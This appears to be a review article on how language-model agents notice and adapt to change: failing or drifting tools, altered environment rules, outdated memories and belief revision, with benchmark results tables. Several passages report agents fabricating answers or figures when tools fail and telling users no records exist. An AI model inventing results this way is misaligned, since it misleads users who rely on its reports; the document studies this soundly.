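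The researchers ran two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. Faults cut the average task score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. How agents responded to a failed call depended heavily on the framework. In the framework that prompts the model to plan a new set of calls each round, agents switched tools after 68% of failures and stopped calling tools after 11%. In the other two, they switched after 33% of failures and stopped after 44% in one and 49% in the other. In all three, they called the same tool again after roughly a fifth to a quarter of failures.

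These results provide little evidence about how agents adapt when a tool they have learned to trust breaks. In most runs, a single permanent fault affected every tool from the first call, so the agent never saw a healthy tool and couldn't avoid the fault by switching tools. In Kaynar and colleagues' study, the faults also started with the first matching call. Both studies tested how agents handle a tool that is already faulty when they first use it.

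### Does a larger model cope better?

The evidence on model size is mixed. The larger Llama model gave more correct answers and fewer fabricated ones than the smaller one. In the MCP study, the 120B model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the 20B model, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a moderate advantage for either.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared more models, on 400 tasks. Performance under faults improved 3.66 times more slowly with model size than performance without them. The study separately varied how long a fault lasted and whether it was visible. A temporary fault affected only the first call to a tool. A visible fault produced an error message, and a hidden one produced a wrong result in the correct format. The researchers ran each test with a standard prompt and again with one that warned that tools might fail. The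 table shows success rates for two of the strongest models.

| Model and prompt | No fault | Visible, temporary | Visible, lasting | Hidden, temporary | Hidden, lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76% | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

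A visible temporary fault needed only one retry, yet it reduced Sonnet's success rate by 28 percentage points. Warning Sonnet to expect trouble removed almost the whole loss, so it was able to recover but often didn't without the warning. In Bayesian terms, the warning resembles a higher hazard rate. It barely lowered either model's success rate when no tool was faulty, but success rates don't show how many unnecessary checks the models made.

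### Do agents use repetition to tell the faults apart?

Repeating a failed call is a simple way to find out whether a fault will last. Suppose temporary and lasting faults are equally common and look the same, and that each retry of a temporary fault succeeds half the time, as in Kaynar and colleagues' study. After three failed retries, the odds are 8 to 1 that the fault is lasting. If nine faults in ten are lasting, as in the MCP reports, the agent has good reason to switch after the first failure.

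There is little sign that agents reason this way. Iannillo and colleagues read the 120B model's reasoning in the one framework that recorded it for every round, and found no case where the model distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one. It usually guessed that it had used the wrong parameters, then tried a small variation or a similar tool. They conclude that agents treat all failures as potentially temporary, but if that were the whole explanation, we would expect agents to have repeated calls more often. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that occurred were not permanent, so we can't tell from this study whether agents respond differently to such faults.

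Retrying doesn't seem to have made agents more honest in Kaynar and colleagues' study. Among runs with lasting faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated answers 7% of the time, compared with 21% for those that repeated it once or not at all. But the second group includes the runs with the most misleading faults, because a tool that returns incomplete data doesn't visibly fail. When access was denied outright, agents fabricated answers 11% to 15% of the time, however often they retried.

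Many retries are also poor tests of the tool because the agent changes its request. Kraishan (2026) found in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22% of trials with a fault, but rarely with identical arguments. If a call with new arguments succeeds, the agent can't tell whether the tool recovered or the old arguments were wrong.

In a proper test, temporary and lasting faults would produce the same error message and begin only after the tool had worked for a while. The test could then measure how many times an agent retries before switching away from the tool, and whether it retries less when most earlier faults have been lasting.

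### Wrong results that look normal

Kraishan's main experiment compared errors agents could see with errors they had to infer. Six models worked on 24 tasks, and most trials included a single fault, after which the tool worked normally again. Each fault was therefore an outlier rather than a regime change. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91% of trials with an error message, but in only 59% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem in 27% of trials without a fault, so the wrong value raised the rate by only 32 points. Telling agents to check each result didn't improve detection.

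Models that reasoned before answering noticed problems 9 percentage points less often than their separately trained non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. Reasoning did help in Kaynar and colleagues' study, which tested the same agents with and without written reasoning. Removing it raised fabrication from 17% to 26%.

Agents may have overreacted to one of Kraishan's error messages, which said that a tool was unavailable. After that message, 40% of trials reached the same final state as a fault-free run, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63% of the time. The tool was available again on the next call, so agents may have believed the message and given up too soon. The evidence is indirect, because Kraishan did not report how often agents tried the tool again.

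Some tools give misleading results even when they are working as designed. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied commercial data services that report success when they misinterpret a request. One service found 28,417 people when the job level was "vp", but none when it was "vice_president". When a company-size filter was in the wrong format, the service ignored it and returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no filter.

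The researchers sent altered requests to services from 27 providers. When the tool's formal specification listed the allowed values or format, all 111 invalid requests produced an error. When only the written description mentioned them, 44 of 61 invalid requests failed silently. Twelve language models then tried to use such services. For one field, the description gave only one example of at least 18 accepted terms, and all 88 attempts to search for something else used a term the service didn't recognise. After the researchers added the accepted terms to the specification, none of 89 attempts failed.

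Agents rarely investigated an empty result. They tried again with a different value in only 11 of the 94 conversations that ended with no records found, and none of those attempts recovered the data. In 41% of the conversations, the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. The researchers have a competing interest because they are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services.

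These services had behaved this way all along, so there was no change for the agents to detect. But if a provider renamed its categories in the middle of a job, the same symptom would appear. The agent's earlier results could then help it notice, because a search that had returned thousands of people would suddenly return none. Li and colleagues did not test this.

### When the interface or behaviour changes

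A tool's interface can change while the tool does the same job. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested such changes on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. Adding outdated examples to a tool's description lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and renaming or reordering its parameters lowered it by 0.7 points. Adding one similar but irrelevant tool lowered it by 4.7 points. GPT-4o mini, an older commercial model, lost only 2.5 points on a different set of tasks with several changes at once.

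The small losses don't show that an agent would notice a renamed parameter halfway through a job. The models saw the new interface in their prompts and had no record of using the old one. An agent whose context held 50 successful calls with the old parameter name might well keep using that name. An automatic check could usually catch that mistake easily, as it could most of the new errors in this experiment.

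Changes in what a tool computes are harder to catch. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite after which old code can still run but produce different results. For instance, a newer version of Python adds decimal numbers more accurately, so its totals may no longer match those stored in a ledger. The researchers listed possible repairs for 52 affected programs and found that 41% of the wrong repairs would pass a check on ordinary inputs. Adding one unusual input, chosen from the official description of the update, reduced this to 6.5%.

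The extra input also helped when language models wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran without errors, the share that passed fell from 52% to 11% for gpt-oss-20B. The share fell less, from 71% to 48%, for GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost commercial model that made few mistakes.

An agent can't detect a tool update that affects only unusual inputs, however many ordinary inputs it tries. If the old and new versions give the same result on every input the agent uses, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its observations before and after the update is zero, so no detector can find the change from those results. The agent has to try an input on which the versions differ, and without a description of the update, it has to guess which one.

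## Do agents notice when the hidden rules of an environment change?

An agent can find some changes in a tool, or in its environment as a whole, only by trying the right input. To study this, researchers build small artificial worlds whose rules the agent has to discover, and then change one of the rules. The agent can run a test as soon as it suspects a change, whereas CUSUM has to wait for the next observation.

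### Pushing the door again

Suppose an agent has learned that a door opens on nine pushes out of ten, and this time it stays shut. Before the push, there was a 5% chance that the rule had changed and the door no longer opened at all. The failure is ten times as likely under the new rule as under the old one, so the probability of a change rises to 34%. The agent can now take a detour, which adds ten steps, or push again, which takes one step.

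| Failed pushes so far | Probability that the rule has changed | Chance that the next push works | Average steps saved by pushing again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 59% | 4.9 |
| 2 | 84% | 14% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 98% | 2% | −0.8 |

The agent should therefore give up after three failures. If it did other work and passed the door only once every 50 steps, it would need 100 steps to make the second and third attempts. Repeating the push right away gets the evidence sooner and leaves less time for anything else to change, although it doesn't make each attempt more informative.

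Repeating a failed action only helps the agent tell a changed rule from bad luck. To test whether the door now needs a key, the agent should push it while holding one, because a push without the key would fail whether the door needed a key or had stopped working altogether. Repeats are also weaker evidence if failures cluster, as they would if something jammed the door for a few minutes. As in bandit problems, an agent that tests only after a surprise will miss changes to rules it isn't using.

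### Monopoly with altered rules

Researchers were testing agents on changed worlds before language-model agents became common. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited proposals for a programme called SAIL-ON. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme sought systems that could cope when their assumptions about the world, including its rules, failed. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports a SAIL-ON test in which an agent played 100 games of Monopoly per trial. Partway through each trial, the evaluators altered the game and kept the alteration. The agent detected between 32% and 90% of the alterations, depending on the kind. Winning did not show that it had noticed a change: in the category with the 32% detection rate, it won 82% of its games, compared with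 76% when nothing had changed.

SAIL-ON measured false detections and slow detections separately. *NovPhy* (2023), which uses SAIL-ON's measures for a physics game, counts a trial as correctly detected only if the agent reports a novelty after the change and never before it, and measures the delay separately. This criterion is strict, since an agent with a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game would raise one, and so fail, in about 40% of trials where the change came after 50 games. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) also runs its detectors in the unaltered environment to count false alarms.

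### Finding the frame where a rule changed

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutumnBench, which includes a change-detection task in each of 43 grid worlds. Some resemble video games, and others imitate processes such as plant growth. The agent first explores without a goal. It can click on cells, press arrow keys or do nothing, and it can reset the world any number of times. It then chooses when to enter a second version of the world, which starts out normal and later breaks one of the old rules. The agent has to press a button when it finds the change, then look back through the frames and pick the first one that shows the change.

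An agent gets full marks for naming the right frame or the one before it, and nothing for an earlier frame. If it names a later frame t, and the change showed at frame t\*, its score is

1.377 / (1 − x·e^(−x)) − 1.178, where x = t / t\*.

An answer that names a frame twice as late as the right one scores 0.71, and one that names a frame three times as late scores 0.44. The score never falls below 0.20, however late the named frame is.

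| Model | Change detection | All three kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 22.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.8% | 39.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.5% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3, 235B | 7.7% | 15.7% |

The other two kinds of task are predicting hidden parts of a frame and planning a route to a goal. Opus 4.6, the newest model tested, was well ahead on both but no better than o3 or Gemini 2.5 Flash at detecting changes.

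People scored 90.2% across all the tasks and outscored the models on each kind, but this figure overstates how well a typical person did. Warrier and colleagues had about 20 people attempt each problem and took the 80th-percentile score, so a problem that only a quarter of them solved could still count as fully solved. Each model had one attempt per problem.

The models' scores are very low even without the comparison. Warrier and colleagues found that an agent acting at random triggered the change within 1,000 steps 80% of the time, averaged over the 43 worlds. If such an agent always named its last frame, it would score at least 16%, a higher score than half of the models got.

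### Too early, too late or never triggered

A late answer always earns about 0.20 or more, so a model that averages less than that must have scored zero on some tasks. Qwen3 scored zero on at least 61% of the tasks, Sonnet 4 on at least 52% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on at least 42%. A zero means the model named a frame before the change or never finished the test, so lateness can't be the main problem for Qwen3 or Sonnet 4. For the three higher-scoring models, the averages don't show whether early or late answers lowered the scores more.

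Poor exploration can cause an agent to fail in two ways. First, the agent may never trigger the change, which takes effect only when it does something specific. The random agent needed 900 steps or more to trigger the change in five of the worlds, and in two it never did. Second, the agent may not know the old rules well enough to see that one has been broken. During the exploration phase, people saw 92.5% of each world's conditional rules in operation, while the models saw between 69% and 83%. Each model tended to score higher across all the tasks in worlds where it had seen more of the rules.

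Warrier and colleagues suggest that people also use resets as experiments, replaying almost the same actions with one variation. They scored how closely the actions just after each reset matched those just before it, with 1 meaning an exact replay. People averaged 0.64, and the models between 0.19 and 0.36. This may explain part of the gap between people and models, but it doesn't explain the differences among the models. o3's resets were the least systematic, yet it had the highest change-detection score. Sonnet 4 saw more of the rules than the other models measured but had the second-lowest score.

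One published record suggests that agents may also find rules in random movement. In a world that the benchmark classes as random, a blue cell tended to move one step at a time. After a handful of key presses, Sonnet 4 concluded that the left key moved the cell right and the other three keys moved it left. When the cell later moved without a key press, the model noted an "established oscillation pattern". When the cell then took three steps in the same direction, the model wrote that the pattern had shifted to "linear upward movement". The cell was probably moving at random, which the model could easily have checked by resetting the world and pressing the same key several times. The record comes from a frame-prediction task, but an agent that treats chance movements as rules will also find that those rules fail when nothing in the environment has changed.

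Randomness doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle, though, because the first three models tested did better overall in the random worlds than in the others. AutumnBench defines the change as the first observation that would have been impossible under the old rules. An agent that knew those rules perfectly would need only that one observation, so the task mostly tests what the agent learned beforehand, not how it weighs ambiguous evidence. Agents are also told that a change will come, so the task doesn't test whether they would notice one while busy with something else.

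### A rule that changes during the job

AdaExploreBench gives no such promise. In each of its 256 episodes, the agent makes 96 decisions in a setting such as factory scheduling. Every case has eight numbers, of which only three matter, and the agent chooses among four actions of increasing strength. The hidden rule belongs to one of four types:

- It adds up the three factors, so that a high value on one can make up for a low value on another.
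- It requires all three to meet their conditions.
- It requires only one of them to do so.
- It checks them in order of priority and follows the first that is decisive.

The cases come in 12 batches of eight. Before each batch, the agent can make up to 16 test cases and see how well each action would have done. After the fifth, sixth or seventh batch, one of the three factors is replaced by another without notice, and one of the remaining two reverses direction. For example, a falling production rate might call for stronger action before the change and weaker action after it.

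Wang and colleagues ran eight models on these episodes and seven of them on matched episodes without the change. In the table, a decision score of 0 is equivalent to choosing at random and 100 is perfect. The change-recognition score is also out of 100 and penalises both missed changes and false alarms.

| Model | Decisions, rule changes | Decisions, rule stays the same | Change recognition | Reported the same rule before and after |
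|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67 | – | 64 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 62 | 62 | 48 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 53 | 68 | 45 | 29% |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 38 | 51 | 26 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35 | 41 | 10 | 66% |
| Gemma 4, 12B | 21 | 23 | 10 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 12 | 12 | 14 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8 | 9 | 6 | 33% |

In the first batch after the change, decision scores fell by an average of 27 points among the six models that had learned something about the old rule. Much of that drop is excusable, because an agent couldn't know about the change until it tested the rule again. The slow recovery is more informative. At least 40 decisions followed every change, but over the last two batches all six models still scored 7 to 19 points below their level before it.

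GPT-6 Sol evidently reacted to the rule change by investigating, although its scores were nearly equal in the two versions. It tried about 92 different cases per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. DeepSeek tried 97 with the change and 85 without it, while GPT-6 Luna's counts were almost the same, at 22 and 21. Comparing these counts gives better evidence of noticing than the scores do, because the matched episodes without a change show how much each model would have explored anyway.

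### Did the agents revise the rule?

AdaExploreBench has no noise, so the same test always gives the same result until the rule changes. If an agent repeats an old test and gets a different result, that proves something has changed. Repeating tests doesn't count against the score. After the change, DeepSeek repeated an average of 16 earlier tests, Gemini 10, and GPT-6 Luna fewer than one.

Within the stronger models, agents tended to recognise changes better in episodes where they repeated more tests. The correlation was 0.59 for GPT-6 Sol and 0.66 for the larger Qwen model. This may be partly because an agent that already suspects a change has more reason to repeat its tests. Repeating tests also wasn't enough by itself, since DeepSeek repeated more tests than Gemini but was worse at recognising changes.

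When Wang and colleagues forced the models to run tests before every batch, decision scores didn't improve on average, and GPT-6 Sol's fell by 8 points. The larger Qwen model got better at reporting what had changed, with its change recognition score rising from 26 to 39, but its decision score rose by only one point.

Leaving the earlier decisions and their results in the agent's context helped more. By default, the benchmark removes the details of finished cases. When it kept them, six of the seven models improved, four of them by more than 15 points, even though part of the record described a rule that no longer applied. The seventh, the larger Qwen model, lost 4 points and almost stopped repeating its old tests. It may have relied too much on the outdated part of the record.

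Across all models, 36% of episodes ended with the agent reporting exactly the same factors and directions as before the change. The agent may not have noticed anything, or it may have seen contrary results and explained them away. It may also never have worked out the original rule, especially in the case of the weakest models.

Agents identified 34% of the changes in which a new factor replaced an old one, but only 11% of those in which a factor's effect reversed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because they got credit for a reversal only if they had the factor's direction right both before and after the change.

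In one factory-scheduling episode, GPT-6 Sol missed a reversal in the rules even though its own test had produced evidence of it. Before the change, a falling production rate called for stronger action, and afterwards a rising one did. Just after the change, the agent tested two cases that differed only in this trend. The payoff for authorising overtime, one of the stronger actions, was −0.08 when production was falling and 0.12 when it was rising, the opposite of what the old rule implied. The agent still chose the strongest action for a case in which production was falling steeply, and earned −0.33 when the best choice would have earned 0.50. At the end, it correctly named the new factor but still gave the old direction for the production trend.

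### Noise and change in the same game

To test whether an agent can tell changed rules from bad luck, an environment needs both. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) built one in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*. The agent has to collect three keys in a grid and leave through a door, but it sees only the nearby cells. Up to 20% of the cells it sees are shown incorrectly, and up to 10% of its moves fail by chance. Every 25 steps the "weather" can shift, changing how reliable actions are and how much energy they use. Every 50 steps the game moves the agent to another place. At step 100 the agent's own abilities change, so that moves fail more often or scanning uses more energy.

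With every source of noise and change switched on, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each won between 34% and 50% of games on a 6×6 grid, and between 26% and 38% on a 10×10 grid. Qwen3, run without reasoning, won one game out of 150. These figures don't separate the difficulty caused by noise from that caused by changing dynamics. Many wins also came too early to involve much change. GPT-5 mini's wins on the smallest grid took 23 steps on average, so a typical win came before the first shift in the weather. For all four of the stronger models, the average win took fewer than 100 steps on every grid, so the change in the agent's abilities can have had little effect on most wins.

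Pezeshkpour and Hruschka then turned off all the factors and varied one at a time. Moderate noise seemed to help GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, while heavier noise hurt Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the game relocated it every ten steps, perhaps because this reduced how much it had to explore. But each result comes from only five games. A model that wins half its games in the long run would still win at most one or at least four out of five 38% of the time, so most of these differences could be chance.

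The researchers varied noise, hidden cells, spreading hazards and relocation. Relocation is a disruption but leaves the rules unchanged, and hazards that spread at a constant rate are part of a single regime. The real regime changes are the weather shifts and the change in the agent's abilities, and neither was among the four factors. A statistical model fitted to all the games linked weather shifts to more losses for GPT-5.2. However, the shifts came on the same schedule in all the main games, alongside every other difficulty, and were off in the single-factor games, so the model could not reliably separate their effect from the rest. Playing the same maps with noise alone, shifts alone, both and neither would separate the effects of noise and shifts.

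Even that experiment wouldn't show that an agent had inferred a change from its own failed moves, because the instructions warn that the environment can shift and the game's event log can announce a shift when it happens. To show that, the researchers would also have to alter what the agent reads.

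## Do agents notice when what they remember or were told stops being true?

An agent can sometimes learn of a change from a single sentence in its context, without having to infer it from failed calls or surprising payoffs. The sentence might be a customer's remark about a new flat or a message saying that an earlier reading was wrong. The agent then has to work out which of its existing beliefs the sentence affects.

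### Was the belief wrong, or has the world changed?

Suppose an agent's notes say that a customer lives in Leeds, and a new message gives an address in York. Either the notes were wrong from the start or the customer has moved. The next parcel should go to York either way. The agent only needs to correct its earlier work if the notes were wrong, because then last month's parcel went to the wrong house.

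Logicians call a correction a revision when it takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and an update when it brings stored beliefs in line with a world that has changed. Katsuno and Mendelzon drew this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). Friedman and Halpern give an example of each in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*. A scientist who changes a theory of physical laws after an experiment is revising, because the laws didn't change during the experiment. A database that lists Table 7 in Office 1 and is then told that it is in Office 2 needs an update, because someone probably moved the table.

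Friedman and Halpern show that revision and update both follow from one procedure. The agent starts with a view of how plausible each possible history of the world is, then discards the histories that contradict its observations. In revision, the agent assumes that the facts in question never change. Update allows them to change, but the agent favours histories in which unusual events happen as late as possible, so it always explains a surprise by a recent change.

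An agent that can't tell whether its note was wrong from the start or has gone out of date needs an initial estimate of how likely each is. If one in ten of its notes contains a mistake and one customer in a hundred has moved since the agent wrote the note, an address that differs from the note is about ten times as likely to mean a mistake as a move. The share of customers who move corresponds to the hazard rate for a failing tool.

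### Memories that a later remark makes invalid

People often mention a change without saying which older facts it affects. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models work this out. In one example, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and asks for advice on gear. Months later, the user mentions breaking a leg playing basketball and asks how to recover. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should now suggest another way to travel.

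Some changes in the benchmark concern the remembered fact itself, such as when a user who lived in Seattle signs a lease and sets up utilities in Portland. Others affect it indirectly, as the broken leg affects the commute. The indirect changes should be harder for the model, because it has to make a connection that nobody has stated.

There are 400 scenarios. In each, the researchers placed the two conversations in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, mostly about unrelated matters. They then asked three questions, each in a separate copy of the conversation so that one couldn't give away the answer to another:

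- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- A question with a false premise takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The model has to correct the premise.
- An ordinary request, such as one for this week's commute plan, mentions neither the old fact nor the new one. The model has to use the new one unprompted.

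In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the remembered fact itself, and the second is for indirect changes.

| Model | Direct question | False premise | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 4% | 39%, 23% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 41%, 25% | 2%, 2% | 42%, 24% | 22% |
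| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% | 16% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the existing models, with an overall accuracy of 55.2%. Models released since may do better.

In scenarios where the remembered fact itself had changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change 92% of the time when asked directly, but gave suitable help in response to an ordinary request only 71% of the time. So in at least 21% of these scenarios, it could say that the old fact no longer held but still gave advice that ignored the change. For the Qwen model, the figure is at least 37%.

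The false-premise scores are harder to interpret, because a model may notice that the user no longer cycles and still write a bicycle maintenance plan because the user asked for one. Kumaran and colleagues found that models were similarly ready to give up a correct answer when an adviser contradicted it. The user still gets a plan based on an outdated fact, but the low scores probably reflect deference as well as a failure to notice the change.

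Some of the expected answers are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who was settled in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into a boot. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday. In another, a user who cycles to work breaks a leg. The leg will heal, so the agent should suspend its memory of the cycling commute rather than delete it.

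A larger limitation is that STALE measures missed changes but not false alarms, because all 1,200 of its questions concern a fact that has stopped being true.

### Is retrieval or reasoning at fault?

An agent that relies on stored notes can fail because its search missed the new fact, or because the model had the new fact and didn't use it.

In the table above, the models received the old and new conversations directly, so a failed search can't explain their errors. Chao and colleagues also tested memory systems that do search, and examined the best existing one, LightMem, in detail. On ordinary requests, LightMem retrieved the new fact 68% of the time, but still answered wrongly in 79% of those cases. These rates and its overall scores imply that the new fact was among the retrieved notes in 63% of its failures on ordinary requests, 69% on direct questions and 77% on false premises. A perfect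 search would therefore not have prevented most of the failures, unless it also changed which other notes were retrieved with the new fact.

The memory system around the model may matter a lot. On direct questions, the old fact came first in LightMem's search results 88% of the time, and the new one only 5% of the time. When LightMem stored a new fact, the outdated one was among the three closest existing notes in 60% of cases, but the system flagged only 3% of those outdated notes as needing changes. These tests used GPT-4o mini, an old and fairly weak model that scored only 9% when it read the conversations directly.

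In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of leaving an old fact beside the new one. They gave two open models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer and replaced any earlier ones they contradicted. In one condition, the models received the newest version of a fact and three unrelated statements. In the other, the outdated version took the place of one unrelated statement.

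Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B both answered all 74 questions correctly when no outdated version of the fact was present. Adding the outdated version cut accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and 87.8% for Qwen3 14B, and all 50 errors gave the outdated answer. The models could see the correct fact and had instructions for choosing between the versions, so they failed to use the evidence they had.

The test favored the outdated answers, though, because the newer statements were invented and the older ones often matched what the models had learned in training. One question asked who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated answer was Pierre Beaumarchais, who did write it, and the newer one was Thomas Kyd. Both models said Kyd when that was the only answer they were given, so they weren't just refusing to contradict general knowledge. But Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate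 the effect of a statement being older from the effect of its being familiar. An experiment with invented people and places would do so. Also, neither model reasoned before answering, and the larger one lost much less than the smaller one, which suggests that stronger models might lose very little on such a simple choice.

Retrieving more material also lowered accuracy. On a set of 100 questions, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the search returned about 34 statements instead of four, even though the newest version was always among them.

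Tests on real facts give similar results and also show where retrieval causes the errors. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rode for. Both the old and the new statement name the cyclist, so similarity to the question gives a search no basis for ranking the new one higher. The search put an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 93% of the time, but the outdated one usually stayed in the list. One of the two language models given the results did worse with the sorted list than with the original.

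Murshed also compared two memory systems that returned the same first result for all 468 test questions. One removed outdated versions of facts, and the other kept them further down the list. When the lists showed no dates, answers based on the cleaned list were more accurate by 30 percentage points for one model and 66 for the other. Much of this gap reflects missing information rather than poor reasoning. The harness had the dates but left them out, so a model that saw two versions of a fact had little except their order to tell it which was current.

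Search gets worse when users shorten names. After introducing someone as Marcelo Ebrard, a user will usually write just "Ebrard". When every later statement used a short form, the plain similarity search put the current version first 11% of the time, down from 46%. The oldest statement has the full name, so it probably matched the question best. Even with sorting by date, the figure fell from 93% to 74%.

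So the task determines which of the two faults matters more. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found the same in a general memory test that rarely involved contradictions. On questions that needed a single fact, the search found the supporting text 86% of the time, so most of the difficulty lay in answering. On open-ended questions, it found the text less than half the time. Fixing the search is necessary in cases like these, but the experiments with both versions in view show that it isn't enough.

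### Beliefs that move without a change

An agent can also make the opposite error and change its beliefs when nothing relevant has happened. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their position on 51 political questions, on topics such as gun control. The models then read up to 80,000 words of text by or about political and historical figures and answered the same questions again. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of tool implied a political position.

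| Model | Stated positions that changed after reading | Choices of action that changed after reading |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 14% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7% | 16% |

Nobody had asked the models to reconsider, and no policy or event had changed between the two rounds of questions. When the models searched for material themselves, their stated positions moved less, by 2% to 11%. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with conservative texts, while most of the shift with progressive texts came early.

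These figures probably overstate the error. A model may give a different answer the second time by chance, and a political book contains arguments, some of which may be good reasons to change position. But a reader should allow for a committed advocate's book presenting only one side. The study's most quoted figure, a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs, is weaker evidence of drift because it came after ten rounds of debate with another model trying to persuade it.

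Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices changed about twice as often as its stated positions. Anyone who monitored it only by asking for its opinions would have missed many of the changes.

*BeliefShift* (2026) proposes an index for assessing how models track a user's beliefs across sessions. The index is meant to separate changes caused by new evidence from those caused by the model's own bias. Such bias might, for example, lead an assistant to gradually attribute a view to a user who never expressed it.

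### Scoring updating, staying and ignoring together

*Belief Revision* (2024) tested whether models failed to change their beliefs when they should have, or changed them unnecessarily, by giving them new premises that sometimes undermined an earlier conclusion and sometimes did not. Models that did better when a change was needed typically did worse when it wasn't. This pattern can arise when some models change their beliefs more readily than others but are no better at judging when to do so.

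*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) added a third requirement, that models ignore irrelevant messages. Its benchmark, BeliefTrack, has two tasks. In one, the model sees sets of three numbers, each labelled by whether it fits a hidden rule, and lists every candidate rule that is still possible. In the other, it reads measurements from an electrical circuit and lists the faults that could explain them. A program can calculate the right list after every message.

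Suppose the candidate rules are "the numbers ascend", "they add up to more than 10" and "the largest and smallest differ by no more than 5". The model is given 3, 8, 1 with the label "no". The numbers add up to 12, so the second rule is eliminated and the other two remain. Later, a message corrects the label to "yes". Only the second rule fits the corrected label, so the model has to bring back a candidate it had eliminated.

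The table gives failure rates for Qwen3.5-9B, the stronger of the two models in the main test.

| Failure | Hidden rules | Circuit faults |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong after further evidence that changed nothing | 47% | 43% |
| Wrong after a correction | 60% | 63% |
| Right without an irrelevant message, wrong with one | 84% | 95% |

The scoring is strict, since the model failed a case if it made the error in any of three attempts. A 47% failure rate could therefore mean a per-attempt error rate anywhere from 19%, if errors were independent and all cases equally hard, to 47%, if the model always failed the same cases. The first two rows also count any wrong list as a failure, so a model that never found the right list fails both, even though it neither abandoned a correct answer nor kept an outdated one.

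The third row avoids this problem because it counts only cases where the model was right without the irrelevant message. These messages agreed with the model's own prediction, claimed authority or applied pressure, such as a time limit. Claims of authority harmed performance most. None of the messages contained evidence about the rule or the circuit. Xu and colleagues call them noise, but they have little in common with random variation in a tool's results, so the high failure rates are better evidence of susceptibility to social pressure than of how a model would respond to an unlucky run of calls.

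Both of the other errors became more common when the relevant evidence was further back. Models were more likely to lose a correct list after more redundant readings, and more likely to mishandle a correction that arrived later. When the researchers asked models to rank all the candidates, rules that a correction should have restored often stayed near the bottom. In other cases, the model ranked a correct candidate first but still left it off its list. This resembles, on a smaller scale, the gap STALE found between recognising a fact and using it.

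Larger models also made mistakes in a pilot test of 135 rule-discovery cases with irrelevant messages, where GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates of 20% to 47%. Instructions to track the evidence explicitly gave Qwen3.5-9B little consistent help, but training against the correct lists reduced all three failures.

BeliefTrack tests revision, although it calls one type of error "failed update". Its hidden rule never changes, and a correction means that an earlier label was wrong. STALE tests update, because the user's life has changed. A good score on one wouldn't guarantee a good score on the other. A fuller benchmark would include both and test whether agents can identify which earlier conclusions were true at the time.

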